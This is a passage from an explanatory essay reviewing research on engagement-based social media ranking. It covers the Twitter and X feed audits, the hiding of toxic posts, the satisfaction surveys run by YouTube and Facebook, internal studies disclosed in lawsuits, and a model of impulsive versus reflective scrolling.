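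A chronological feed is still biased toward accounts that post constantly, and the most common authors in participants' chronological feeds were Reuters and the *New York Times*. The ranked feed contained fewer news outlets, more tweets by people the participant did not follow, and older, more popular tweets. Its median tweet was 15 hours old and had 744 likes, compared with an hour and a half and 39 likes in the chronological feed. The comparison therefore measures everything the algorithm did, including adding tweets from accounts the participant did not follow, and not only how it ordered tweets from accounts they did.

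People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so years of ranking had probably shaped the chronological feeds too. The audit may therefore understate the algorithm's influence. Some of the ranking may also have been unrelated to engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had changed its code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied.

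### Angrier politics

Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how far left or right it leaned and whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards the other side.

Authors in the ranked feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and their tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side by 0.24 standard deviations each. A standard deviation here is the typical difference between two users' chronological feeds, so ranking raised the anger in the average feed by nearly half that difference.

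Participants saw at least slight anger in 18 percent of the chronological tweets and 26 percent of the ranked ones. Among political tweets, the share in which they saw anger was 52 percent in the chronological feed and 62 percent in the ranked feed, and the share expressing hostility to the other side was 37 percent and 44 percent. The two feeds contained about the same amount of politics, so the algorithm mainly changed which political tweets people saw.

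Reading the ranked tweets also made participants themselves angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly happier, by 0.12. It lowered their opinion of their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less anger, the only one of their five main predictions to fail. They had reasoned that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back, and that people come back to things that make them feel good.

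Readers may misjudge an author's mood, especially when they dislike the author's politics. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the same tweets, and got similar results. But the ratings capture a reaction to one tweet moments after reading it, and do not show a lasting change in anyone's views. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect of the ranking algorithm on how people felt about their political opponents over up to three months.

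### Whether users wanted the tweets

Readers may be glad to have seen an angry tweet, so Milli and colleagues asked participants, for every tweet, whether they want to be shown tweets like it when they use Twitter. Participants could answer yes, no or indifferent.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: not wanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
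| Political tweets: not wanted | 16% | 22% |

Across all tweets, participants preferred the ranked feed by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. These figures come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). Its averages also imply that roughly a quarter of the tweets were political. Since the ranked feed did worse on that quarter but slightly better overall, it must have done better on the rest. So the algorithm seems to have been reasonably good at choosing non-political tweets, such as those about jokes, sport and hobbies, but bad at choosing political ones.

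The near-tie is still hard to reconcile with treating engagement as a measure of what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that users spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If time spent reveals preference, users clearly prefer the ranked feed, but when they judged tweets one by one, they rated tweets from the two feeds almost equally.

However, the question allowed only one kind of yes, so a tweet that a participant would have hated to miss counted the same as one she found mildly pleasant. If the algorithm is good at finding the occasional excellent tweet, the ratings understate its value. It is also unclear whether "tweets like" this one means tweets with the same subject, author or tone.

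Participants' political leanings may also partly explain the result for political tweets. About three-quarters of participants leaned left, and the ranked feed raised the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets they saw from 8 to 16 percent. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets stayed at 21 percent. Participants may therefore have disliked some tweets because they came from political opponents, however calmly they argued. People who dislike seeing the other side's views may be better informed as a result, but they do not endorse the experience.

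### A feed rebuilt from users' answers

The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from each person's pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random. They also tried a variant that took half a point off any tweet expressing hostility to the other side. Because the original scores are whole numbers, this penalty only breaks ties, so a hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranks above any tweet she was indifferent to.

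This table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | Twitter's ranking | Users' answers | Users' answers, hostile tweets lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
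| Reader wants such tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

The last row is large because the researchers picked the tweets using the same answers they then averaged, so the other rows are more informative. When people were shown the tweets they said they wanted, most of the extra anger, partisanship and hostility disappeared, so users' stated preferences do not explain why Twitter's ranking contained so much of them.

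However, the rebuilt feed had a larger share of political tweets that agreed with the reader, and a smaller share from opponents, than either of the original feeds. Nearly all of its reduction in hostility came from tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the reader's opponents made up 33 percent of its political tweets, compared with 34 percent in Twitter's ranking. So many participants were happy to see hostile tweets as long as the targets were other people. The rebuilt feed was also not clearly better than Twitter's ranking in how it made readers feel about their opponents.

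The rebuilt feed succeeded if the aim is to show people what they endorse. But their endorsement is an unreliable guide if the aim is also to expose them to other views or to stop them from sneering at each other. Breaking ties against hostile tweets substantially cut the share of political tweets hostile to the reader's opponents, to 17 percent, without increasing the share that agreed with the reader.

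The experiment also chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected by Twitter's algorithm, while a platform can choose from vastly more. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained enough of them. Milli and colleagues knew each person's answer to every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of those answers.

### Personal values and the For You feed

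In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked users what mattered to them in life instead of asking about individual posts. They checked whether X promoted posts that expressed those values.

The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants in effect ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and security, by how important they were to them. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which researchers have tested in many cultures. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's For You feed, which X ranks, and Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. The researchers then used a language model they had trained on human judgements to label the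 values each post expressed. For example, a post about helping a sick neighbour would express caring, and one demanding tougher policing would express security.

A complaint about "my feed" can refer to two things, which the researchers measured separately. One is the inventory, the posts from followed accounts that X could have shown. The other is amplification, which of those posts X was more likely to put in the For You feed. For each, the researchers used a rank correlation to compare its order of values with the participant's own. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

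For the inventory, the average correlation was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed their values. For amplification it was −0.150, so X was somewhat more likely to promote posts expressing values that the user ranked low. It promoted posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable, concern for all people and protecting nature.

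A correlation of −0.150 is weak, and the researchers appear to have used one amplification figure for each value across many users, not a separate set for each person. If so, the result is that the values X generally promoted in late 2024 were not those that most people rank highest, which is a little different from X misreading each user. Most people also find it easy to say that they value caring, and someone may sincerely value it and still prefer to read about crime or football. The measure shows whether a feed expresses a person's values, not whether she endorses the posts in it, though the two are related.

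Participants had some sense of the gap but underestimated it. They thought the algorithm was slightly aligned with their values, but on average it was slightly opposed to them. Another study of X, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), found that when users ranked their feeds by their own values, the order was unrelated to the engagement-based one.

The inventories of Democrats and Republicans matched their values equally well, but the correlation for amplification was −0.229 for Democrats and only −0.041 for Republicans. In Epstein and colleagues' preregistered replication, the correlations were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The replication is stronger evidence for a difference between the parties than for the claim that X promotes values its users reject. Together, the two studies suggest almost no relationship between amplification and values for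 Republicans.

### Why an angry reply can look like approval

X's ranking learns from engagement, so Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in users' behavior and recorded participants' likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

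People like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. If a user writes an indignant reply to a post calling for the abolition of public libraries, X's system records the reply, and its model predicts a higher chance that the user will reply to similar posts. A predicted reply raises a post's score, so those posts move up the feed. The user then sees more posts against libraries and replies to some of them, which trains the model further. A user who hated the original post just as much but scrolled past it would not have raised the predicted chance of a reply. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, but someone who wants to argue is unlikely to mute the other person first.

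Replies can add a lot to a post's score even though they are rare. They made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement in the study, but in the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, a 1 percent chance of a reply adds as much to the score as a 27 percent chance of a like.

The company had reason to value replies so highly, since conversations keep people on the platform and most are presumably friendly. But the same weight applies to friendly and unfriendly replies. A participant in a study of news feeds made the same complaint about likes, saying that a single like on a conspiracy theory had brought many similar posts.

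The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. About 65 of these were replies, split between two parties. They did not test whether changing how people replied, or how much weight X gave to replies, would change the feed. They describe their findings as consistent with the mechanism and call for a causal test.

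Their data suggest a further cause. Across the whole platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to those of Republicans. If X's algorithm favours posts that are popular with everyone, it would push Democrats' feeds away from their values even if Democrats never replied to anything. Some accounts of the research go further than the paper. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, says users engage more readily with posts they object to than with posts they agree with. The correlations in the table show the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than nine-tenths of the engagement.

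### Good news and bad news

People also say they want reliable news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tested whether Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with it. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Half the posts were low quality, such as conspiracy theories and posts from highly partisan pages or from outlets rated poorly by NewsGuard, a company that scores news sources for reliability. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed.

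Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but engaged with both kinds about equally. Their engagement therefore does not show a preference for low-quality posts, but a system trained on that minute of scrolling could not have learned that they valued the high-quality posts more.

The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers interviewed only 20 people and excluded anyone who didn't have it. In the interviews, participants chose from 15 posts to build a feed for one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative). Their feeds resembled a ranking of the same posts by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top.

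They also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, which seems to contradict the one-sided feeds that Milli and colleagues got from users' answers. But the tasks were very different: Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's chose for somebody else after discussing what values a good feed should have. People are probably more inclined to recommend a balanced feed to others than to choose one for themselves.

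### Hiding toxic posts

The feed studies show that ranking and endorsement differ, but they do not show how engagement changes when a feed drops the sort of post people complain about. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in summer 2022. The researchers recruited 742 users, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and recorded their browsing for two weeks. For the next six weeks, without announcing it, they used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, comments and replies from a random part of the group.

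The extension scored each text with a program that predicts what share of people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion. The working paper gives the cut-off for hiding a text as 0.3 (three people in ten), while a ProMarket article by one of the researchers gives it as 0.2. The extension hid about 7 percent of what users would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73 percent.

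As a result, an engagement index combining time, reactions, posts, advertisements seen and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was clearest on Facebook, where users spent 9 percent less time (1.3 minutes a day) and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites that the extension did not alter, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter.

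The experiment didn't include a group whose extension hid harmless posts, so some of the fall could come from having less to look at. The researchers point to other experiments in which changing the feed didn't change time spent, and they found that the mix of topics stayed much the same. The result doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, in which filtering changed what people saw but not what they did.

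Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that a user may dislike seeing a toxic post and still be unable to resist opening the comments. If so, higher engagement with toxic posts would not show that people want them or are worse off without them, as revealed preference would imply. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, though clicking earned them nothing. To find out whether participants minded the posts, the researchers then asked how much they would need to be paid to read similar ones in a future task.

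People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but the evidence was only suggestive. The price was no different for a post with swearing than for the clean version, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining. So curiosity explains some of the clicks, and satisfying it may leave people worse off when the post is hateful, but the experiment does not show that people don't want toxic posts in general. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote in their January 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". They left that claim out of the abstract of the May 2026 revision and reported only that toxic content triggers curiosity.

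A more recent experiment gives further reason to doubt that people would be better off without toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic content from desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. This time the researchers also hid a similar amount of randomly chosen content from another group, whose mental health did not change.

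The researchers' best explanation for the worse symptoms is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Many rude posts come from friends and acquaintances, or from people on the user's own political side, and hiding them removes part of a conversation. The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from their peers and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions revolve around topics more than friendships. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side agreed with the user's own politics, which fits the earlier finding that Milli's participants did not mind hostility towards their opponents. Worse symptoms do not prove that users would have endorsed the hidden posts, and they might still prefer a feed without them. But an outsider's judgement that a post is nasty is a poor substitute for asking the people who read it.

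### Ratings, browsing and online panels

Milli's survey participants spent about half an hour on some twenty tweets and answered several questions about each, but on a phone they would have scrolled past many of them in a second. An unwanted tweet that takes a second to pass may not bother anyone much. People may also report stronger emotions after studying a tweet than they would feel in passing, and some participants probably got tired, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

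The slowness of surveys is less of a defect when measuring endorsement, however, because it makes people reflect. A survey cannot show whether people would be happier with a feed built from their answers, or would even open it. Nobody in the audit used the rebuilt feed.

The evidence on engagement comes from ordinary use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift in opinions suggests that what X promotes can affect people after they have read it, which ratings of single tweets could not establish. The main weakness is that the studies measured engagement and endorsement in different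 people, at different times. The strongest test would follow the same users through weeks of normal browsing on each feed and ask them regularly which posts they were glad to have seen.

The samples are another reason for caution. Milli's participants came from an online panel of people who do small tasks for money. Of them, 53 percent were under 35 and 56 percent were Democrats, compared with 33 percent and 43 percent of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. These differences matter less for the hostility results than for the overall ratings, because the increases in partisanship and hostility appeared among left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. Epstein's study used quotas for party, gender and ethnicity. But both studies needed people willing to let researchers' software read their feeds in a desktop browser, and these people may use X differently from those who only open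 it on a phone.

Both datasets also come from unusual periods. Milli and colleagues collected theirs within months of Musk's purchase of Twitter, and Epstein and colleagues collected their main sample in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, when politics was more prominent than usual. The audit found the largest gap between ranking and endorsement in political content, so the gap may well be smaller when people are discussing politics less, or on a platform where people mostly watch non-political videos.

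## What platforms learned from surveying their own users

Platforms can run a test that outside researchers of X could not, in which they randomly change the feeds of millions of users, survey some of them, and record what all of them do for a year. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, five of the seven platforms said they already surveyed users about individual posts or videos. Little of this work is public. The evidence comes from company blogs, papers by company staff, leaked documents and court filings. The people who released each of these chose what to include.

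### YouTube counts clicks, then minutes, then stars

YouTube's recommendations once relied heavily on clicks. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, who works on the system, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. She clicks on one promising title after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match, but each of those videos would count as a success if judged only by clicks.

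In 2012 YouTube began to use watch time as well, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube kept the change and later reported that it brought more people back in the long run. But watch time has a similar flaw. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. This is a fairly low bar if, as several workshop participants said, people rarely choose anything below four on such scales. One version of YouTube's survey addressed this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". According to Arab News, YouTube has used its survey to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, hoping to prevent the bad feeling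 that follows hours of uninspired programmes.

Goodrow gives no figure for how often people give a low rating to a video they watched for a long time, so the size of the gap at YouTube is unknown. The company's behaviour suggests the gap is big enough to matter commercially. YouTube accepted a large fall in views to get a better measure, and it sends out millions of surveys a month, according to an employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*.

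YouTube also sometimes overrides users' survey answers. For example, it demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even when viewers are very satisfied with them.

### What a handful of answers can predict

Few people answer these surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou attaches the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers answer it less than 2 percent of the time. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers.

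Companies train a model to predict how users who didn't answer a survey would have answered it. The model uses data the platform already has, such as how long the person watched, whether they liked the video and what they usually watch. Suppose people who finish a cookery video and then open another from the same channel usually give it five stars, while those who finish it and close the app usually give it two. The model will then predict a higher rating from a viewer who opens another of the channel's videos than from one who closes the app, though both watched to the end. YouTube checks its model's predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training data. *USM* (2024) describes a similar model for a short-video feed, trained on one survey about satisfaction and another about inappropriate content.

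The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a model that accurate would correctly pick the higher-rated of two viewings about 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people answer carelessly and their moods vary. Even a small improvement over chance can be useful across billions of recommendations. Li and colleagues found that behavioural data easily outweighed the few survey answers during training, so they reserved part of their model for the answers. They report that this raised satisfaction in live tests and was good for business.

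Kuaishou's data also offer some support for treating engagement as a guide to what people want. Viewers who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they did with the average video, and satisfied viewers had engaged more. So behaviour and survey answers usually agree, at least for short videos and satisfaction in the moment. But the survey question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, and it asks about one video rather than an hour of viewing.

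Li and colleagues also treat agreement between users' answers and their behaviour as evidence that the survey works. This is standard practice, but a company that chooses its questions this way will tend to discard the ones that would have revealed a large gap between the two.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

In Facebook's best-documented comparison, a survey asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a *New York Times* report based partly on internal documents, describes how posts that many people saw were more likely to be rated bad. An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote found this pattern especially among the 1 or 2 percent of posts with the greatest reach.

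Facebook staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The outcome was described in an internal summary as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", Facebook's term for visits. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved this version.

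Roose and colleagues do not say how much visits fell, so outsiders cannot tell whether Facebook rejected a large improvement to avoid a small loss. A Facebook spokesman told them that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no power over such decisions.

The fall in visits doesn't show that people wanted the demoted posts, because an alarming post can bring someone back to follow the argument whether or not she is glad to have seen it. The survey doesn't quite show that people wanted the posts gone, either, since someone can enjoy cruel gossip and still think it is bad for the world. Workshop participants said that asking "Do you like this post?" often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it is good for the world. According to former employees, Facebook chose the second question because the answers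 matched its other measures of misinformation.

Facebook also asked whether posts were "worth your time", which is closer to endorsement. In a 15-day test in 2020, using predicted answers to that question to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. A 2022 analysis examined a model trained on small signs of displeasure, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using it in ranking raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3 percent and cut what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent.

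Political posts were a particular problem, and outside researchers later found the same on Twitter. In 2021 Facebook stopped using a user's predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank political and health posts differently from other posts.

Surveys about Facebook as a whole were much less useful to the company. In 2018 it changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Among users who got the new ranking, 0.5 percent more reported the highest level of satisfaction than among those who kept the old one, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. An internal document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A team that has two weeks to decide whether to launch something can detect a change in visits long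 before a change in how people feel about Facebook.

### When the answer changes after a year

Short tests can mislead a company even about engagement. In an experiment whose result Meta, Facebook's parent company, published in 2022, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. At first they spent less time on Facebook than users who got the usual notifications, but after a year they were spending more (summarised in Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026).

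Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than others and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

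Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. They worked harder on their searches but gradually came back less often. A company that measured only the first few days of activity could have mistaken their frustration for interest.

But these cases are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues wrote up a workshop of 26 people from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom did not think such reversals were common. The participants agreed that the public literature overstates how common reversals are because they make better stories. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Pinterest found that notification badges, the small marks that show users something is waiting, raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first and still raised it by 2.5 percent later.

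However, two months may not be long enough for some reversals to appear, and changes to content quality were one of three areas where participants said reversals were more common. Most experiments last between three days and three months. If Facebook had kept the stronger demotion of "bad for the world" posts for a year, visits might have recovered, as watch time did at YouTube, but it chose the version that did not reduce visits in the test.

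The notification experiment is only indirect evidence about endorsement, since Facebook reported what people did, not what they thought. People who come back more after a year of fewer interruptions probably like the app better, though they may also have kept a habit they would rather lose. Meta (2022) reports a similar change at Instagram, which stopped choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them and instead sent those most likely to change what people did. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not fall. Many of the earlier clicks apparently came from people who would have opened the app anyway.

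### How many users report a problem

Facebook's researchers also asked people whether their use was harming them. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and matched the answers to four weeks of activity records. They counted use as problematic only if someone reported both a serious harm and a problem with control. Harms included losing sleep "very often" because of Facebook and serious damage to relationships or work. Control problems included having "very little or no control" over time spent and being very concerned about missing posts.

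By this definition, 3.1 percent of American users had a problem. They spent 21.6 percent more time on Facebook than similar users, visited more often late at night, and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the previous month. Yet they rated their time on Facebook as 9.1 percent more valuable. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people can get value from Facebook and still feel over-reliant on it.

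These users also spent a smaller share of their time in the news feed and sent 62.7 percent more messages. This is surprising because in the earlier studies people regretted scrolling and rarely regretted messaging. Those studies compared sessions of the same person, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared different people. People going through a break-up, for example, were 2.4 times as likely to report a problem, and they may message friends all night without regretting any one conversation.

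A second internal study, which the *Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2021, produced much higher numbers. The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users* summarises the findings. The researchers estimated that 12.5 percent of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or more than 360 million people, were affected, including about 10 percent of US users.

Meta responded that the definitions were different. Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, writes in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) that the second study deliberately covered more, including whether people felt guilty about their use. In the notes published with the study, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Meta adds that some questions assumed a problem existed, such as one that asked how often people struggled to control their time on Facebook, not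 whether they did. Meta also cautions that the estimates depend on how the researchers weighted the sample, and that people in different countries may have understood the questions differently.

These are reasonable objections, and the Instagram study in which people overestimated their own addiction supports the worry about leading questions. But they don't make 3.1 percent the right number. Cheng and colleagues call it an upper bound, meaning that stricter definitions would give a lower figure, but looser definitions could give a higher one. Their definition excludes someone who "sometimes" loses sleep to Facebook and has "a little control" over it. Their survey also missed people whose accounts were deactivated at the time.

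According to The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026), the plaintiffs' brief in a federal lawsuit against Meta and other companies alleges that Meta researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55 percent of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1 percent, and that the company published only the second figure. The 55 percent comes from the plaintiffs' reading of documents that were still under seal. It is close to the 57 percent of Allcott's participants who said they used their phones too much, so "mild" problematic use may be little more than the common wish to cut down.

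Raychoudhury also argues that people overuse every new technology, and cites a poll in which 86 percent said they had stayed up past their bedtime to watch a show. This is true, but social media stands out. When Allcott and colleagues asked people which activities they did too much or too little of, social media and smartphones ranked near the top, alongside exercise, saving and unhealthy food, while television ranked lower.

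### A break that few teenagers took

In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, Meta and Google were found liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The verdict doesn't show how many users wanted to use the platforms less, and the most relevant internal figures come from related cases.

In August 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a lawsuit against Meta by 29 American states about Take a Break, a feature that teenagers could turn on to remind them to stop scrolling. Stanciuc's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped* (2026) reports that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) found that Meta had accurately projected internally that 99 percent of teenagers would not use optional break features.

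Low use of a little-known setting is weak evidence of what people want, so it doesn't show that teenagers were happy with their use. CNA's *Instagram head Mosseri, at children's addiction trial, says few teenagers knew* (2026) reports that Mosseri also said few of them knew about the feature. Defaults also matter a great deal. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 percent of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. In the 2020 experiment, too, few people had been using time limits, but most set them once the researchers walked them through it.

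### What companies publish and what leaks out

Companies have an interest in publishing results that make their products look good. Goodrow wrote in his post that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. He did not mention that watch time fell in the first three weeks, though he had described the drop for a book published in 2018. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that Meta and TikTok have each classified millions of American minors as having harmful or problematic use, and that this information is largely missing from the risk assessments they publish in the European Union.

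Leaks and lawsuits distort the evidence in the other direction. Journalists look for the most alarming finding, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the passages most likely to win damages. Headlines can present an employee's draft estimate as something the company secretly knew. The second Facebook study is an example, since its researchers widened the definition partly so that new tools would help more people. Companies may run fewer such studies if they learn that any of them could end up in court.

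I give most weight to results that hurt whoever disclosed them. YouTube had no reason to invent a 20 percent fall in views. Facebook employees wrote to colleagues that demoting posts had reduced visits, which explains a decision that makes the company look bad. I would need to see the underlying study before relying on a damaging percentage in a plaintiffs' brief or a flattering one in a company blog.

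In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on a project called Mercury to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* describes filings by American school districts. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The districts allege that Meta then stopped the work and did not publish it. Meta says the methodology was flawed. It may have been, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and report that they do. Independent experiments have the same weakness, but their methods and results are published, so readers can judge how much it matters.

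## A model of a well-meaning platform that maximizes engagement

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that social media feeds would hold people for longer than they would like even if platforms were not pursuing advertising profit. They model a platform that aims only to benefit its users and show that it can still fail them, because it has data on how long people stay but not on whether they are glad they stayed. A browser plug-in that reordered someone's feed based on her past activity could make the same mistake, since it would have the same information.

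Their paper presents a mathematical model and has no data on real users, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It is useful for working out when longer sessions mean happier users.

### Two selves and one visit

In the model, a user scrolls through items such as posts or videos, and two selves share control over when she stops. The reflective self thinks ahead and knows what she wants from the visit. The impulsive self reacts faster, and only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective self, so "benefit" here means benefit as that self judges it.

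The model describes a feed with three quantities. The first, v, is an item's average value to the reflective self while that self still wants more. The second, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, later items in the visit are worth nothing to it. The third, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user continues whether or not the reflective self wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that time to the user.

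While she still wants more, it makes no difference which self is in control, because both would go on. This stage lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. She sits through another p/(1 − p) items on average, losing W on each. Adding the two stages gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

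expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits tend to go. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

### Two ways to double a session

Suppose each item is worth 2 to her and the time it takes is worth 1. The feed starts with q = 0.9 and p = 0, so after each item there is a one in ten chance that she has had enough, and the impulsive self never interferes. She watches 10 items on average and gains 1 from each, for an average total benefit of 10.

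The platform's engineers then test two changes. One adds videos that keep the reflective self interested for longer, which raises q to 0.95. Sessions grow to 20 items and her benefit to 20. The other adds videos that are hard to stop watching, which raises p to 10/11 and leaves q at 0.9. Sessions again grow to 20 items, but she still wants only 10 of them. The time she loses on the other 10 cancels what she gains from those she wants, so her benefit is 10 − 10 = 0.

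The engineers see average session length double after each change. If they read this as a sign of satisfaction, as revealed preference suggests, they will be equally pleased with both.

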